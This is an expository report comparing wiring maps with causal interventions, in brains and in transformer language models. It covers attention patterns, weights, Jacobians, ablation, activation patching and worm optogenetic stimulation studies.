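# Wiring and causal influence in neural networks: how far attention patterns, weights and Jacobians can replace interventions

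## Three kinds of connection and how they apply to a transformer

A neural network is a set of units joined by links, through which one unit's activity can change another's. In a brain, the units are neurons and the links are synapses. In an artificial network, the units are numbers that a computer calculates, and the links are weights, the numbers it multiplies them by. Neuroscientists have made complete maps of the synapses, called connectomes, for a few small animals. The developer of an artificial network has every weight in a file. Can someone with such a map tell which units influence which others?

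A map of a network's wiring shows the routes that influence can take, but not how much travels along each of them at a given moment. To find that out, researchers have to intervene by setting or changing one internal quantity from outside and measuring what follows. Interventions take time and money, so people who study large language models often use proxies instead, chiefly the model's weights, its attention patterns and its Jacobians (tables of derivatives). Whether a proxy matches the result of an intervention is an empirical question.

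### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Neuroscientists distinguish three kinds of connection. Structural connectivity is the set of physical links. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the recorded activities of two units, most simply a correlation. Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one unit on another in a given state. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, stress that researchers can report functional connectivity without assuming anything about what produced the dependence. Effective connectivity always has a direction and rests on an explicit causal model.

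Take three neurons, A, B and C. A has a synapse onto B and another onto C, and B has a synapse onto C. Write their activities as $a$, $b$ and $c$, and suppose that

$$b = a, \qquad c = a + g\,b,$$

where $g$ is a gate: 1 when C is in a state to respond to B, and 0 when it is not. The wiring map has the same three links either way.

When the gate is shut, recordings of B and C are perfectly correlated because A drives both, but stimulating B doesn't change C. When the gate is open, the correlation is still perfect, but stimulating B now changes C substantially. The map and the correlation are the same in both states, so neither can show whether B influences C.

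When the gate is open, A's direct effect on C also differs from its total effect. Raising A by one unit raises C by one unit through the synapse between them and by another unit through B, so the direct effect is 1 and the total effect is 2. An experimenter who stimulates A and records C measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter must also hold B constant.

Real synapses have gates of this sort. Stephan, Tittgemeyer and colleagues (2009), in *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models*, point out that a synapse's recent history can strengthen or weaken its transmission within milliseconds, and that transmission can also depend on the receiving cell's voltage and on other inputs nearby. They argue that anatomy constrains effective connectivity without determining it. They fitted 64 models of four visual areas to brain scans from twelve volunteers, varying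 how the models used a separate estimate of how likely each anatomical connection was. The best model let the influence of more probable connections range more widely, whether positive or negative, so a probable connection made a strong influence more plausible but did not fix its size or sign.

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing directed effective connectivity of cortical neuronal networks from measurements*, state that one neuron can influence another only if anatomical connections link them, but that a physical connection may go unused during a particular activity. They model the network as $dx/dt = F(x)$ plus noise, and define the effective connectivity from unit $j$ to unit $i$ as the derivative $\partial F_i/\partial x_j$, evaluated at the state the network would settle into without noise. Together, these derivatives form a Jacobian matrix. In the three-neuron example, the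 corresponding derivative of C's activity with respect to B's is $g$.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer is the type of network behind today's large language models. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The description below comes from *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), and much of it goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

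Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer takes the current vector at each position as input and adds the result of its calculation to that vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the token's original vector plus everything earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream.

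An attention head is the component that moves information between positions. To update position $i$, it adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV},$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The numbers $a_{ij}$ are the attention pattern. They come from the head's query-key part, a matrix $W_{QK}$ that scores each available position against the current one; a function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The value-output part, the matrix $W_{OV}$, determines what the head carries over from those positions. So the query-key part sets where a head draws from and the value-output part sets what it moves. The two are not equally easy to inspect. Anyone can plot an attention pattern and look at it, as *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) observes, whereas the vectors that a head moves are dense lists of numbers, and no single entry need correspond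 to anything a person could name.

The other main component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model also rescales the vector along the way, a step that Elhage and colleagues leave out of their algebra.

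In a transformer, the fact that two heads are connected is almost uninformative, because every head has a route to every head in later layers. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, a vector that every later layer takes as input. Pairs of heads differ in how well what the earlier head adds matches what the later one reads. Each head uses only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues note that two heads can easily use parts that do not overlap and so never interact.

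Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, turn this into a measure. For an earlier head A and a later head B, they multiply the matrix for what A adds by the matrix for what B picks up, and take the overall size of the product. The route from A's output into B's queries, for instance, has the strength

$$\lVert W_{OV}^{A}\, W_{QK}^{B} \rVert_F,$$

the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. That is their structural connectivity. Their functional connectivity is the correlation between the sizes of two heads' outputs over a large and varied body of text. Here they met the same trouble that neuron A causes in the example above: heads in one layer all take the same residual stream as input, which inflates the correlations between them by orders of magnitude, so they subtract the stream's own size statistically before correlating. They make no claim that transformers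 work like brains, and they offer the two maps as a source of hypotheses for later causal tests.

### What the three proxies measure

Weights are fixed once training ends and are the same for every input. Attention patterns are not: a head computes a new one for each text. A Jacobian also depends on the input, and it is already a causal quantity, because it gives the effect of an infinitesimal intervention. If $y$ is a later vector in the model and $x$ an earlier one, the Jacobian $J$ holds the derivatives $\partial y_i/\partial x_j$, and for a small push $\delta$

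$$y(x + \delta) \approx y(x) + J\delta.$$

A single attention head is enough to show how the three relate. Differentiate what the head adds at position $i$ with respect to the residual stream at position $j$, and the result has two terms:

$$a_{ij}\,W_{OV} \;+\; \text{(the effect of } x_j \text{ on the attention pattern itself)}.$$

The first term is an attention weight times a weight matrix, so knowing only one of them is not enough to determine the term. A head can place nearly all its attention on a token whose vector $W_{OV}$ shrinks to almost nothing. Its attention plot then shows a strong connection even though the head passes on very little from that token. The second term arises because changing $x_j$ also changes how the head distributes its attention, which cannot be determined from the attention pattern or $W_{OV}$.

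The Jacobian includes both terms, but only for small changes around one input. Suppose neuron C stays silent until its input passes 1, and it currently receives 0.4. The derivative is zero, yet a stimulus that adds 1 makes the neuron fire. A derivative taken on one text also may not hold on another, so some tools use an average instead. The Jacobian lens (J-lens), for example, uses a Jacobian averaged over many contexts to read an activation as words.

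### Ablation and activation patching

Most interventions on language models are versions of ablation or activation patching, and one prompt can illustrate both. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured the model's preference for the correct answer, "Mary", as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the correct name's logit is higher than the wrong name's by an average of 3.56, and the model prefers the correct name 99.3% of the time.

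Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher reruns the prompt with the output of one component, such as a head, replaced and measures how far the logit difference falls. The crudest replacement is zero, which gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the head's average output as a kind of constant. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average still indicates that the head was carrying a name, but not which one. Resample ablation instead uses the component's output on a single other input. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, treats zero ablation as outside the model's normal range by construction.

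Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on a different, chosen prompt. Changing the second "John" in the example to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The researcher runs this altered prompt, saves the output of one head at the last position, and runs the original prompt with the saved output substituted. If the logit difference drops, that output carried information about how the two prompts differ. Whatever the prompts share (the English, the store, the drink) stays constant, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching to ablation largely for this reason. In symbols, the experiment compares $f(x)$ with $f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h = \tilde h))$, where "do" means that the researcher sets the head's output $h$ to the saved value $\tilde h$.

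Pasting an activation from the altered prompt into the original tests whether the component is necessary for the right answer, while pasting from the original into the altered prompt tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. A component can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

Ordinary patching measures a total effect, because the model recomputes everything downstream of the change. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to get closer to direct effects. It changes what one head passes to a chosen target and blocks the routes that run through other heads. This corresponds to stimulating A while holding B fixed, although their version still lets the signal pass through MLP layers.

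### How brains and AI models differ as objects of study

*Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) reviews what is missing from connectomes, which are maps of the connections between neurons. Their synapse counts only approximate the strength of a connection. They do not directly give its sign, meaning whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. Researchers predict the sign from the chemical that a neuron releases, but those predictions contain errors, and in the fruit fly glutamate can excite or inhibit depending on the receptor. Maps of chemical synapses also omit gap junctions, the electrical contacts between cells. Each map records one animal at one moment.

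Even complete wiring maps are scarce. Until recently, the roundworm *C. elegans* was the only adult organism whose wiring was fully known, according to *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity* (2025). Researchers have since mapped the wiring of the adult fruit fly, which has about 400 times as many neurons. Stimulating neurons one by one in a living animal is hard, but researchers have done it enough in the worm to compile an atlas of responses.

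The situation is nearly the reverse for an AI model. Chris Olah, a founder of the field of interpretability, writes in his note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without recording noise or synaptic fatigue, and can study the same neurons later, unchanged. They have the weights as well as the connectome, and they can alter any part of the network. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) calls artificial networks "fully observable" and "fully malleable", properties that allow experiments no one could do in an animal.

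Researchers use proxies even though any intervention on a transformer can be run exactly, mostly because there are so many interventions to run. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model that Li and colleagues also analyse, has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes about 508,000 pairs of an earlier and a later head. Testing each pair separately on a single prompt takes at least one run of the model per pair, and that count leaves out the MLP layers. Ferrando and colleagues describe this kind of exhaustive search as impractical for large models. A gradient-based estimate called attribution patching can score every link with two forward passes and one backward pass. The open question for AI models is therefore narrower than the one neuroscientists face. The wiring is known and the experiment is available, but it is uncertain when a proxy that needs less computation gives the same answer.

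To establish whether a lender's model relied on an applicant's name, an auditor has to make a causal claim. Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a picture of the model's attention cannot support such a claim until someone has tested it by intervention. If the lender provides only the picture, the auditor has to know how often such pictures agree with intervention tests.

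## Why knowing every weight does not show what influences what

Someone can know every weight in a network and still misjudge how one unit influences another. This can happen even in networks of three or four units, which are small enough to work out by hand, and the simplest examples are linear.

### Influence as a sum over paths

In a linear network, each unit's activity is a weighted sum of other units' activities plus whatever arrives from outside. Write the activities as a vector $x$, the outside inputs as $u$ and the weights as a matrix $W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the link from unit $j$ to unit $i$. Then

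$$x = Wx + u.$$

Collecting the terms in $x$ gives $(I - W)x = u$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and solving for $x$ gives

$$x = (I - W)^{-1}u.$$

Suppose an experimenter increases the input to unit $j$ by 1 and lets the network settle. Unit $i$ then changes by the $(i, j)$ entry of $(I - W)^{-1}$. That entry is the total effect of $j$ on $i$, while $W_{ij}$ is only the direct effect.

The inverse can be written as a series:

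$$(I - W)^{-1} = I + W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots$$

(Multiplying the right-hand side by $I - W$ cancels everything except $I$.) Each power of $W$ covers paths of one length. The entry of $W^2$ for $j$ and $i$ adds up $W_{ik}W_{kj}$ over every intermediate unit $k$, which covers all the two-step paths from $j$ to $i$, and $W^3$ does the same for three-step paths. Guo and Dong (2025), in *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints*, use this expansion to define total effects, subtracting $I$ to remove each unit's trivial effect on itself. *Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation Models* (2011) credits an equivalent formula to work by Bollen in 1987 and Sobel in 1990. The total effect of one unit on another is found by multiplying the weights along each path between them, from the first to the second, and adding up the products,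 as *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) explains.

If the network has no loops, the series ends at the term for the longest path, and *Estimating Causal Effects in Gaussian Linear SCMs with Finite Data* (2026) builds this into its definition of total influence. A transformer processing a text has no loops, since each layer feeds only later ones. Brains have many loops, so their series converges only if signals die away as they circulate, which requires every eigenvalue of $W$ to have magnitude below 1.

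A network of realistic size has too many paths to inspect one at a time. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can pass through one of 12 attention heads or skip them all. This gives $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion, before counting MLP layers or token positions.

### Strong links without effects, and effects without links

Take three units in which A excites B with weight 0.8 and C with weight 1.0, and C inhibits B with weight −0.8. With the units in the order A, C, B,

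$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1.0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & -0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - W)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1.0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom-left entry is the total effect of A on B. It is zero because the direct path contributes 0.8 and the path through C contributes $1.0 \times (-0.8)$. The direct weight from A to B looks strong, but an experimenter who stimulates A will see no change in B unless they also hold C fixed, in which case B changes by 0.8. Recordings would not reveal the link either, because A and B are uncorrelated if the outside inputs are independent.

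Exact cancellation is a coincidence, and the standard assumptions that Guo and Dong list for inferring causes from data rule it out. Partial cancellation can still mislead. If C inhibited B with weight −0.7, the total effect of A on B would be 0.1, an eighth of the effect implied by the direct link. Opposing contributions also occur in trained language models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) distinguishes "counterweights", directions in a model's activity that respond against a core component, from "relays", which respond along with it. A statistic computed from the saved weights could rank directions by how strongly they were coupled to the core, but distinguishing counterweights from relays required an intervention.

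We can know that a causal path runs from one variable to another without knowing whether the first increases or decreases the second. Guo and Dong give an example from signalling in human immune cells, where experiments have shown that the molecule PIP3 activates the protein Akt. A causal model can correctly include a path from PIP3 to Akt and still imply that PIP3 inhibits Akt. Their method therefore lets researchers constrain the sign of the total effect as well as the existence of a path.

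The opposite mistake is to assume that units without a direct link can't influence each other. Suppose A excites C with weight 1.0 and C excites D with weight 0.9. The entry in $W$ from A to D is zero, but raising A by one unit raises D by $1.0 \times 0.9 = 0.9$. In a list of pairs ranked by weight, A and D would come last, tied with pairs that aren't connected even indirectly.

Pairs like this are common in a real nervous system. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a 2026 study in *Nature*, mapped the brain and nerve cord of an adult fruit fly and estimated the influence of every neuron on every other, about 24 billion scores. The researchers used the formula above, with each weight set to a connection's share of the synapses onto the receiving neuron. They rescaled the matrix so that its largest eigenvalue was 0.99, solved for the activity that a steady stimulus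 would produce, and took the logarithm. Among pairs that start from a sensory neuron, 149,139 with no direct link scored higher than the bottom quarter of directly linked pairs, about twice the number of directly linked pairs that did so.

These scores don't account for cancellation between paths because the team treated every weight as positive. They did this partly because the signs of many connections are still unknown and partly because they wanted a fast estimate of how many steps separate two neurons. In the first example, an unsigned sum of paths would give A an influence on B of $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$, although the true total is zero. The researchers write that the scores are "no substitute for experiments" and use them for provisional inferences.

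Knowing whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory helps only partly. In a linear network, a path with an even number of inhibitory steps has a positive effect, because inhibiting an inhibitor excites whatever comes after it. *Excitatory/Inhibitory “effective connectivity”*, a documentation page for the connectome-analysis tool Connectome Interpreter, counts signed paths this way but notes that inhibiting the middle neuron does nothing if it is already silent. Whether it is silent depends on what the animal is doing, which the wiring map does not record.

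### Redundancy and saturation

The silent neuron is a case of nonlinearity. Suppose each unit passes its summed input through a nonlinear function $\varphi$, so that $x = \varphi(Wx + u)$. A small push $\delta u$ then changes the activities by

$$\delta x = (I - DW)^{-1}D\,\delta u,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of $\varphi$ for each unit in its current state. The sum over paths survives, but the product for each path now includes the slope of every unit that receives a signal along it. A silent unit has a slope of zero and closes every path that runs through it. Unlike the weights, these slopes change from one input to the next, and nobody can look them up in $W$.

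For larger changes, summing over paths no longer works. Elhage and colleagues expand small transformers into paths much like those in the linear network above, but their models have no MLP layers, and the expansion holds each attention pattern fixed. A commenter on the forum post *The residual expansion* points out that the expansion fails with MLPs, because a nonlinear function of a sum is not the sum of the function applied to each part. Suppose the residual stream carries 0.6, an attention head adds another 0.6, and an MLP unit outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1. The unit outputs 0.2, but it would output nothing if it received only one of the two contributions, so no division into separate paths accounts for the 0.2.

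Redundancy is a common result. Let the output of a network be

$$y = \min(1,\, A + B), \qquad A = B = 1.$$

When units A and B are both 1 and the output is $\min(1, A + B)$, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. A slight change to either unit leaves the sum well above 1, so the derivative with respect to each is zero. Ablating either unit alone leaves $\min(1, 1) = 1$, so the output does not change. Ablating both drops it to 0. A researcher who took every derivative and ablated the units one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters, although together they produce the whole output.

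Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network equivalent to this one to argue against both gradients and one-at-a-time perturbation. Their alternative, DeepLIFT, compares the current state with a reference state and divides the difference in output among the inputs. With a reference of $A = B = 0$, it assigns 0.5 to each input. This recovers what the other methods miss, but the credit depends on the reference, and Shrikumar and colleagues say that choosing a good one takes knowledge of the problem.

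Large models have this kind of redundancy. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how models answer questions about pictures that conflict with what they learned in training. Certain attention heads promote the answer that fits the model's prior knowledge. Qwen-VL 7B has 21 such heads, and in 85.5% of the examples where ablating the whole group changed the answer, no single-head ablation did. PaliGemma 3B was less redundant, with a figure of 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of its group's effect.

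How redundant the heads look also depends on what the researcher measures. Single ablations that left the answer unchanged still lowered the favoured answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The final answer, like the cap in $\min(1, A + B)$, hides any change too small to cross a threshold. Measuring the margin removes that cap, but not caps inside the model. Some language models also show self-repair, where backup heads compensate for ablated ones. In GPT-2 small, for example, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that ablating eleven heads together had an effect almost twice the sum of their separate effects.

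Saturation can hide an influence even when only one route exists. Consider an attention head choosing between two tokens whose scores are 10 and 0. Softmax gives the first token a weight of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10}} \approx 0.99995,$$

and the slope of $p$ with respect to the first score is $p(1 - p) \approx 0.000045$. If a researcher lowers that score by 20, the slope predicts that the weight will fall by about 0.0009. In fact the scores are now −10 and 0, the head has switched to the other token, and the weight has fallen by almost 1. The linear estimate is too small by a factor of about 1,100.

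| First score lowered by | Predicted fall in weight (slope × change) | Actual fall in weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00008 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 |

For a change of 1, the estimate has at least the right order of magnitude, but it gets worse as the change grows. Ablation and activation patching often make large changes, so saturation is a worry for attribution patching and other estimates that rely on a single derivative. A single intervention, lowering the score and rerunning the head, still gives the right answer under saturation, whereas it fails under redundancy.

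A partial remedy is to take derivatives in several states. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compares candidate models of a simulated zebrafish circuit by their Jacobians, and averages each Jacobian over 11 states because derivatives vanish where units are saturated. In the softmax example, an average that included states with nearly equal scores would show that the first score can matter a great deal. But that average would describe the head's behaviour across all the included states, so it would no longer estimate the first score's effect for the text where the scores were 10 and 0.

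### One circuit with several patterns of influence

A circuit with loops can settle into different states, each with its own pattern of influence, even when its wiring and conditions stay the same. In *Dynamic effective connectivity of inter-areal brain circuits*, Battaglia, Witt and colleagues (2011) simulated two or three brain areas, each made of thousands of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. They made the areas identical and connected them reciprocally, with the same strengths and delays in every direction. The wiring map of two such areas is symmetric, so it gives no reason to expect either area to influence the other more.

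Strong inhibition within each area made its activity oscillate about 50 times a second. When the coupling between the areas was weak, two areas settled into the same rhythm, with one leading the other. The researchers measured influence with transfer entropy, which is how much one signal's past reduces uncertainty about another signal's future. They found significant influence from the leader to the follower and none in the other direction. Their preferred explanation is that a fluctuation in the leader reaches the follower soon enough to affect it, while a fluctuation in the follower has a longer wait before the leader's next oscillation and is less likely to have an effect.

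Either area can lead the other, and both arrangements are stable with the same synapses. With three areas, there are six stable arrangements. A short pulse of current can reverse the direction of influence by shifting the timing of one area's rhythm, and the circuit then settles into the opposite arrangement within a few cycles. The pulse has to arrive in a narrow part of the cycle. At most other moments, even a fairly strong pulse leaves the direction unchanged.

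Battaglia and colleagues tested whether the reversal affects the signals neurons pass to each other by adding a bundle of strengthened one-way connections in each direction. The bundle from leader to follower transmitted nearly all the information in its source neurons' spikes, while the bundle from follower to leader transmitted information no better than ordinary connected pairs of neurons. A well-timed pulse swapped the bundles' roles within one or two cycles (20 to 40 milliseconds at this rhythm), too fast for the synapses to have been rebuilt.

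With stronger coupling, influence flowed both ways but more from the leader, and with even stronger coupling it became equal. A complete list of weights would show these changes because the connection strengths differ, but a map showing only which areas connect to which would look the same throughout. Even the complete list could not show which area leads.

Transfer entropy is computed from recorded activity, so these results do not measure influence by intervention. Its usual weakness is that a hidden common input can look like influence, but the simulation mostly avoids this because the background noise reaching the neurons was uncorrelated. The simulated brain areas are still idealised, and the paper does not claim that the brain uses the code built to test transmission.

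A transformer cannot do quite the same thing. It has no loops within a single pass, so it computes exactly one set of activations for a given text, and its pattern of influence changes only when the text changes.

### What the wiring does settle

If no path leads from A to B, changing A cannot affect B. In the linear network, this is because the sum over paths has no terms. The rule also holds in nonlinear networks and for changes of any size, because a unit that takes no input from A, directly or through others, cannot respond to A. In GPT-2 small, layer order alone rules out 11,088 of the 20,592 ordered pairs of different heads, since a head cannot affect another in the same layer or an earlier one. A token position cannot affect earlier positions either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* likewise excludes directions that come before the core component, because they cannot depend on output the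 core has not yet produced. For a brain, the rule is only as reliable as the map, and a map that omits gap junctions will show no connection where signals can pass.

Weights can sometimes also give an upper bound on an effect. If no unit's slope exceeds 1 in size, no stimulus can have a larger effect than the sum over paths computed using the absolute value of every weight, provided that sum converges. This bound may be of little practical use: in the cancellation example it is 1.6, while the actual effect is 0. Transformers have no bound this simple, because an attention head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

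Knowing the weights also resolves ambiguities that behaviour alone leaves open. Biswas and Fitzgerald (2022), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, consider one neuron with two inputs and the response $y = \max(0,\, w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$. Suppose we observe that $y = 1$ when both inputs are 1, and that $y = 0$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$. The weights $(w_1, w_2)$ could then be $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(0, 1)$ or $(-1, 2)$. When both inputs are 1, a slight increase in $x_1$ would raise the output with the first pair, leave it unchanged with the second and lower it with the third. The observations establish that the second input has an excitatory connection, but they don't determine the first input's weight, which anyone who has the weights can look up.

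An artificial network's full set of weights and an input together determine the result of every possible intervention, because a researcher can run the model with any activation changed. Nobody can run a connectome this way. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil et al., 2024) explains that the fly's wiring map does not specify how strongly neurons affect each other in the living animal.

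A language model's weights contain the information needed to work out what influences what, but someone has to compute it for a particular input and a particular change. Influence can't be read from a summary of the weights. Li and colleagues write that their weight-based measure of how strongly two heads connect captures one head's capacity to influence another, but does not establish that the model uses that pathway on any given input. The measure also leaves out the MLP layers.

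Comparing whole weight matrices can also mislead about how similarly networks behave. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined 3,400 small networks trained on four tasks, such as keeping track of a position while moving. As they made the tasks harder, independently trained networks became more alike in how their activity evolved over time but less alike in their weights, even after the researchers matched up the units to make the weights as similar as possible.

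Running the model avoids these errors, but each run tests only one intervention. Redundancy can involve large groups of heads, and ablating every combination of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on a single prompt would take about $2 \times 10^{43}$ runs.

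## What stimulation experiments found in mapped nervous systems

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and anatomists have traced the synapses and gap junctions between them in several worms. One laboratory has stimulated almost every one of the 188 neurons in the head and recorded how the others responded, which makes the worm's head the best place so far to compare a wiring map with interventions. A more recent experiment stimulated single neurons in mice whose wiring nobody had mapped, and measured how the influence between the same neurons changed from one situation to another.

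### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used optogenetics, engineering worms so that light activates their neurons. The neurons also contained a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises, which indicates activity, and coloured markers that identified each neuron. The researchers held each worm still, aimed a laser at a spot the size of one neuron for half a second or less, and recorded activity in the rest of the head. Every 30 seconds they targeted another neuron, usually chosen at random. They kept the pulses short so that the neuron would respond about as strongly as it does to a natural odour, which makes the intervention milder than zero ablation in a language model.

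The team recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each. They obtained data on 186 of the 188 head neurons and on 23,433 ordered pairs of a stimulated and a recorded neuron, 66% of the possible pairs in the head. They observed each of these pairs between 1 and 59 times.

They measured the total effect of one neuron on another, through every route. Their paper calls a pair "functionally connected" if the recorded neuron responds when the other is stimulated, but in this report's terms this is effective connectivity.

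Worm neurons are sometimes active without stimulation, so a rise in calcium after a laser pulse may be a coincidence. Testing 23,433 pairs will produce many such coincidences. Randi and colleagues therefore compared each neuron's activity after stimulation with its activity in control recordings without stimulation. They set the threshold so that only about 5% of the pairs they accepted would be false positives. By this test, 1,310 pairs (6%) showed a response, and roughly 65 of them should be false positives.

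Failing that test does not show that a pair has no influence. The researchers may have observed the pair too few times, or the recorded neuron may be too noisy. To identify pairs without a response, they used a separate test with the burden of proof reversed. If $d$ is the size of the effect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the neuron's activity in the control recordings, the two tests are roughly

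$$\text{response: reject } d = 0, \qquad\qquad \text{non-response: reject } |d| \ge 1.2\,\sigma.$$

A pair passes the non-response test only if the data rule out an effect as large as $1.2\,\sigma$, a cut-off that Randi and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary. Pairs that their paper calls "non-connected" may therefore still have a real effect below that size.

*Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022), the preprint of the study, reports that most pairs passed neither test. Some of these undecided pairs include activity that would look like a clear response in isolation. The 6% is therefore a lower bound, and a missing entry in the atlas usually means the answer is unknown.

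### How the responses compare with the wiring

The wiring map helps predict which neurons respond. A neuron was most likely to respond when the stimulated neuron was wired directly to it, and the chance of a response fell as the shortest route between them grew longer. Among the pairs that showed a response, the shortest route averaged 2.1 steps, counting a direct synapse as one. A typical influence in the atlas therefore either passed through at least one intermediate neuron or did not travel along the wiring at all.

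Randi and colleagues note in the preprint that any neuron in the worm can reach any other in four steps or fewer. The rule that influence needs a path therefore excludes almost nothing in the worm, unlike in GPT-2 small.

Many neuron pairs with a direct synapse passed the test for non-response, which Randi and colleagues call an "apparent contradiction with the wiring diagram". This may be partly because their map counts two neurons as wired if even one contact appears between them in any one of four mapped worms. Opposing paths may also cancel the effect of some direct links.

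Synapse counts describe only direct links, but the experiment measured total effects, so comparing the two directly could understate how well the map predicts those effects. The researchers therefore built a simulation in which signals could travel along every path in the map. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, averaged over four mapped worms, and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) on the genes that the two neurons express. They treated ambiguous connections as excitatory. For time constants and other properties, they used values common in models of the worm. They then injected current into each simulated neuron and recorded the peak response of every other neuron.

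Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have larger measured responses. As a prediction of response sizes, though, the simulation failed. Write $y$ for a measured response, $\bar y$ for the average over all pairs, and $\hat y$ for the simulated response multiplied by whatever single factor gives the best fit. The score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, so it did worse than that guess. Noise in the recordings would lower even a correct model's score, but not normally below 0.

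One possible reason for the poor agreement was that the simulation's connection signs and strengths were partly guesses. The neuron AFD, for example, has the molecular machinery to inhibit the neuron AIY through the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide. The researchers let the signs and strengths vary to fit the measured responses, without adding any connections that were not on the map. The agreement improved but remained poor.

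That result does not make the wiring irrelevant, because the simulation also depended on assumptions about timing and nonlinearity, and the fitting procedure treated the network as linear. A later model from the same laboratory, restricted to the connectome but trained on part of the stimulation data, predicted responses much better. Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires" (*Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*).

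### Signals outside the synapses

Neurons can also influence each other without a synapse, through extrasynaptic signalling. They release neuropeptides and other molecules from packets called dense-core vesicles, and these molecules drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with matching receptors. Even a complete map of synapses and gap junctions does not show this signalling.

To find out how much extrasynaptic signalling matters, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. These worms lack a protein that dense-core vesicles need to release their contents, while their ordinary synapses should still work. Many responses remained, as expected if most fast signals travel through wired connections. But a smaller proportion of neuron pairs responded than in worms without the mutation, and the simulation's predictions fitted the mutants better.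 The fit was still poor, so extrasynaptic signalling accounts for only part of the mismatch between the predicted and measured responses.

The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections. The simulation predicted that stimulating RID would have almost no effect on three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, but all three responded strongly. These responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. The three types also have receptors for peptides that RID produces, and the shortest wired routes from RID to them depend on single contacts that appear in only one of the four mapped worms.

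The researchers found 53 pairs that responded in ordinary worms and passed the test for non-response in the mutants. They regard these pairs as candidates for purely extrasynaptic signalling. For instance, stimulating the right-hand AVD neuron reliably activated its left-hand partner only when the vesicles worked. Three of the four wiring maps show no connection between the two, and the fourth shows a very weak one. The signals in the 53 pairs were about as fast as the other signals in the atlas, even though biologists have mostly studied neuropeptides as slow adjustments to how excitable a neuron is.

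The count of 53 is probably an underestimate, because the search misses every pair that communicates both through synapses and outside them, as well as pairs with too little data to pass both tests. The evidence also depends on the mutation affecting only vesicle release. If the mutation also altered the wiring or another kind of signal, a few of the 53 would have another explanation.

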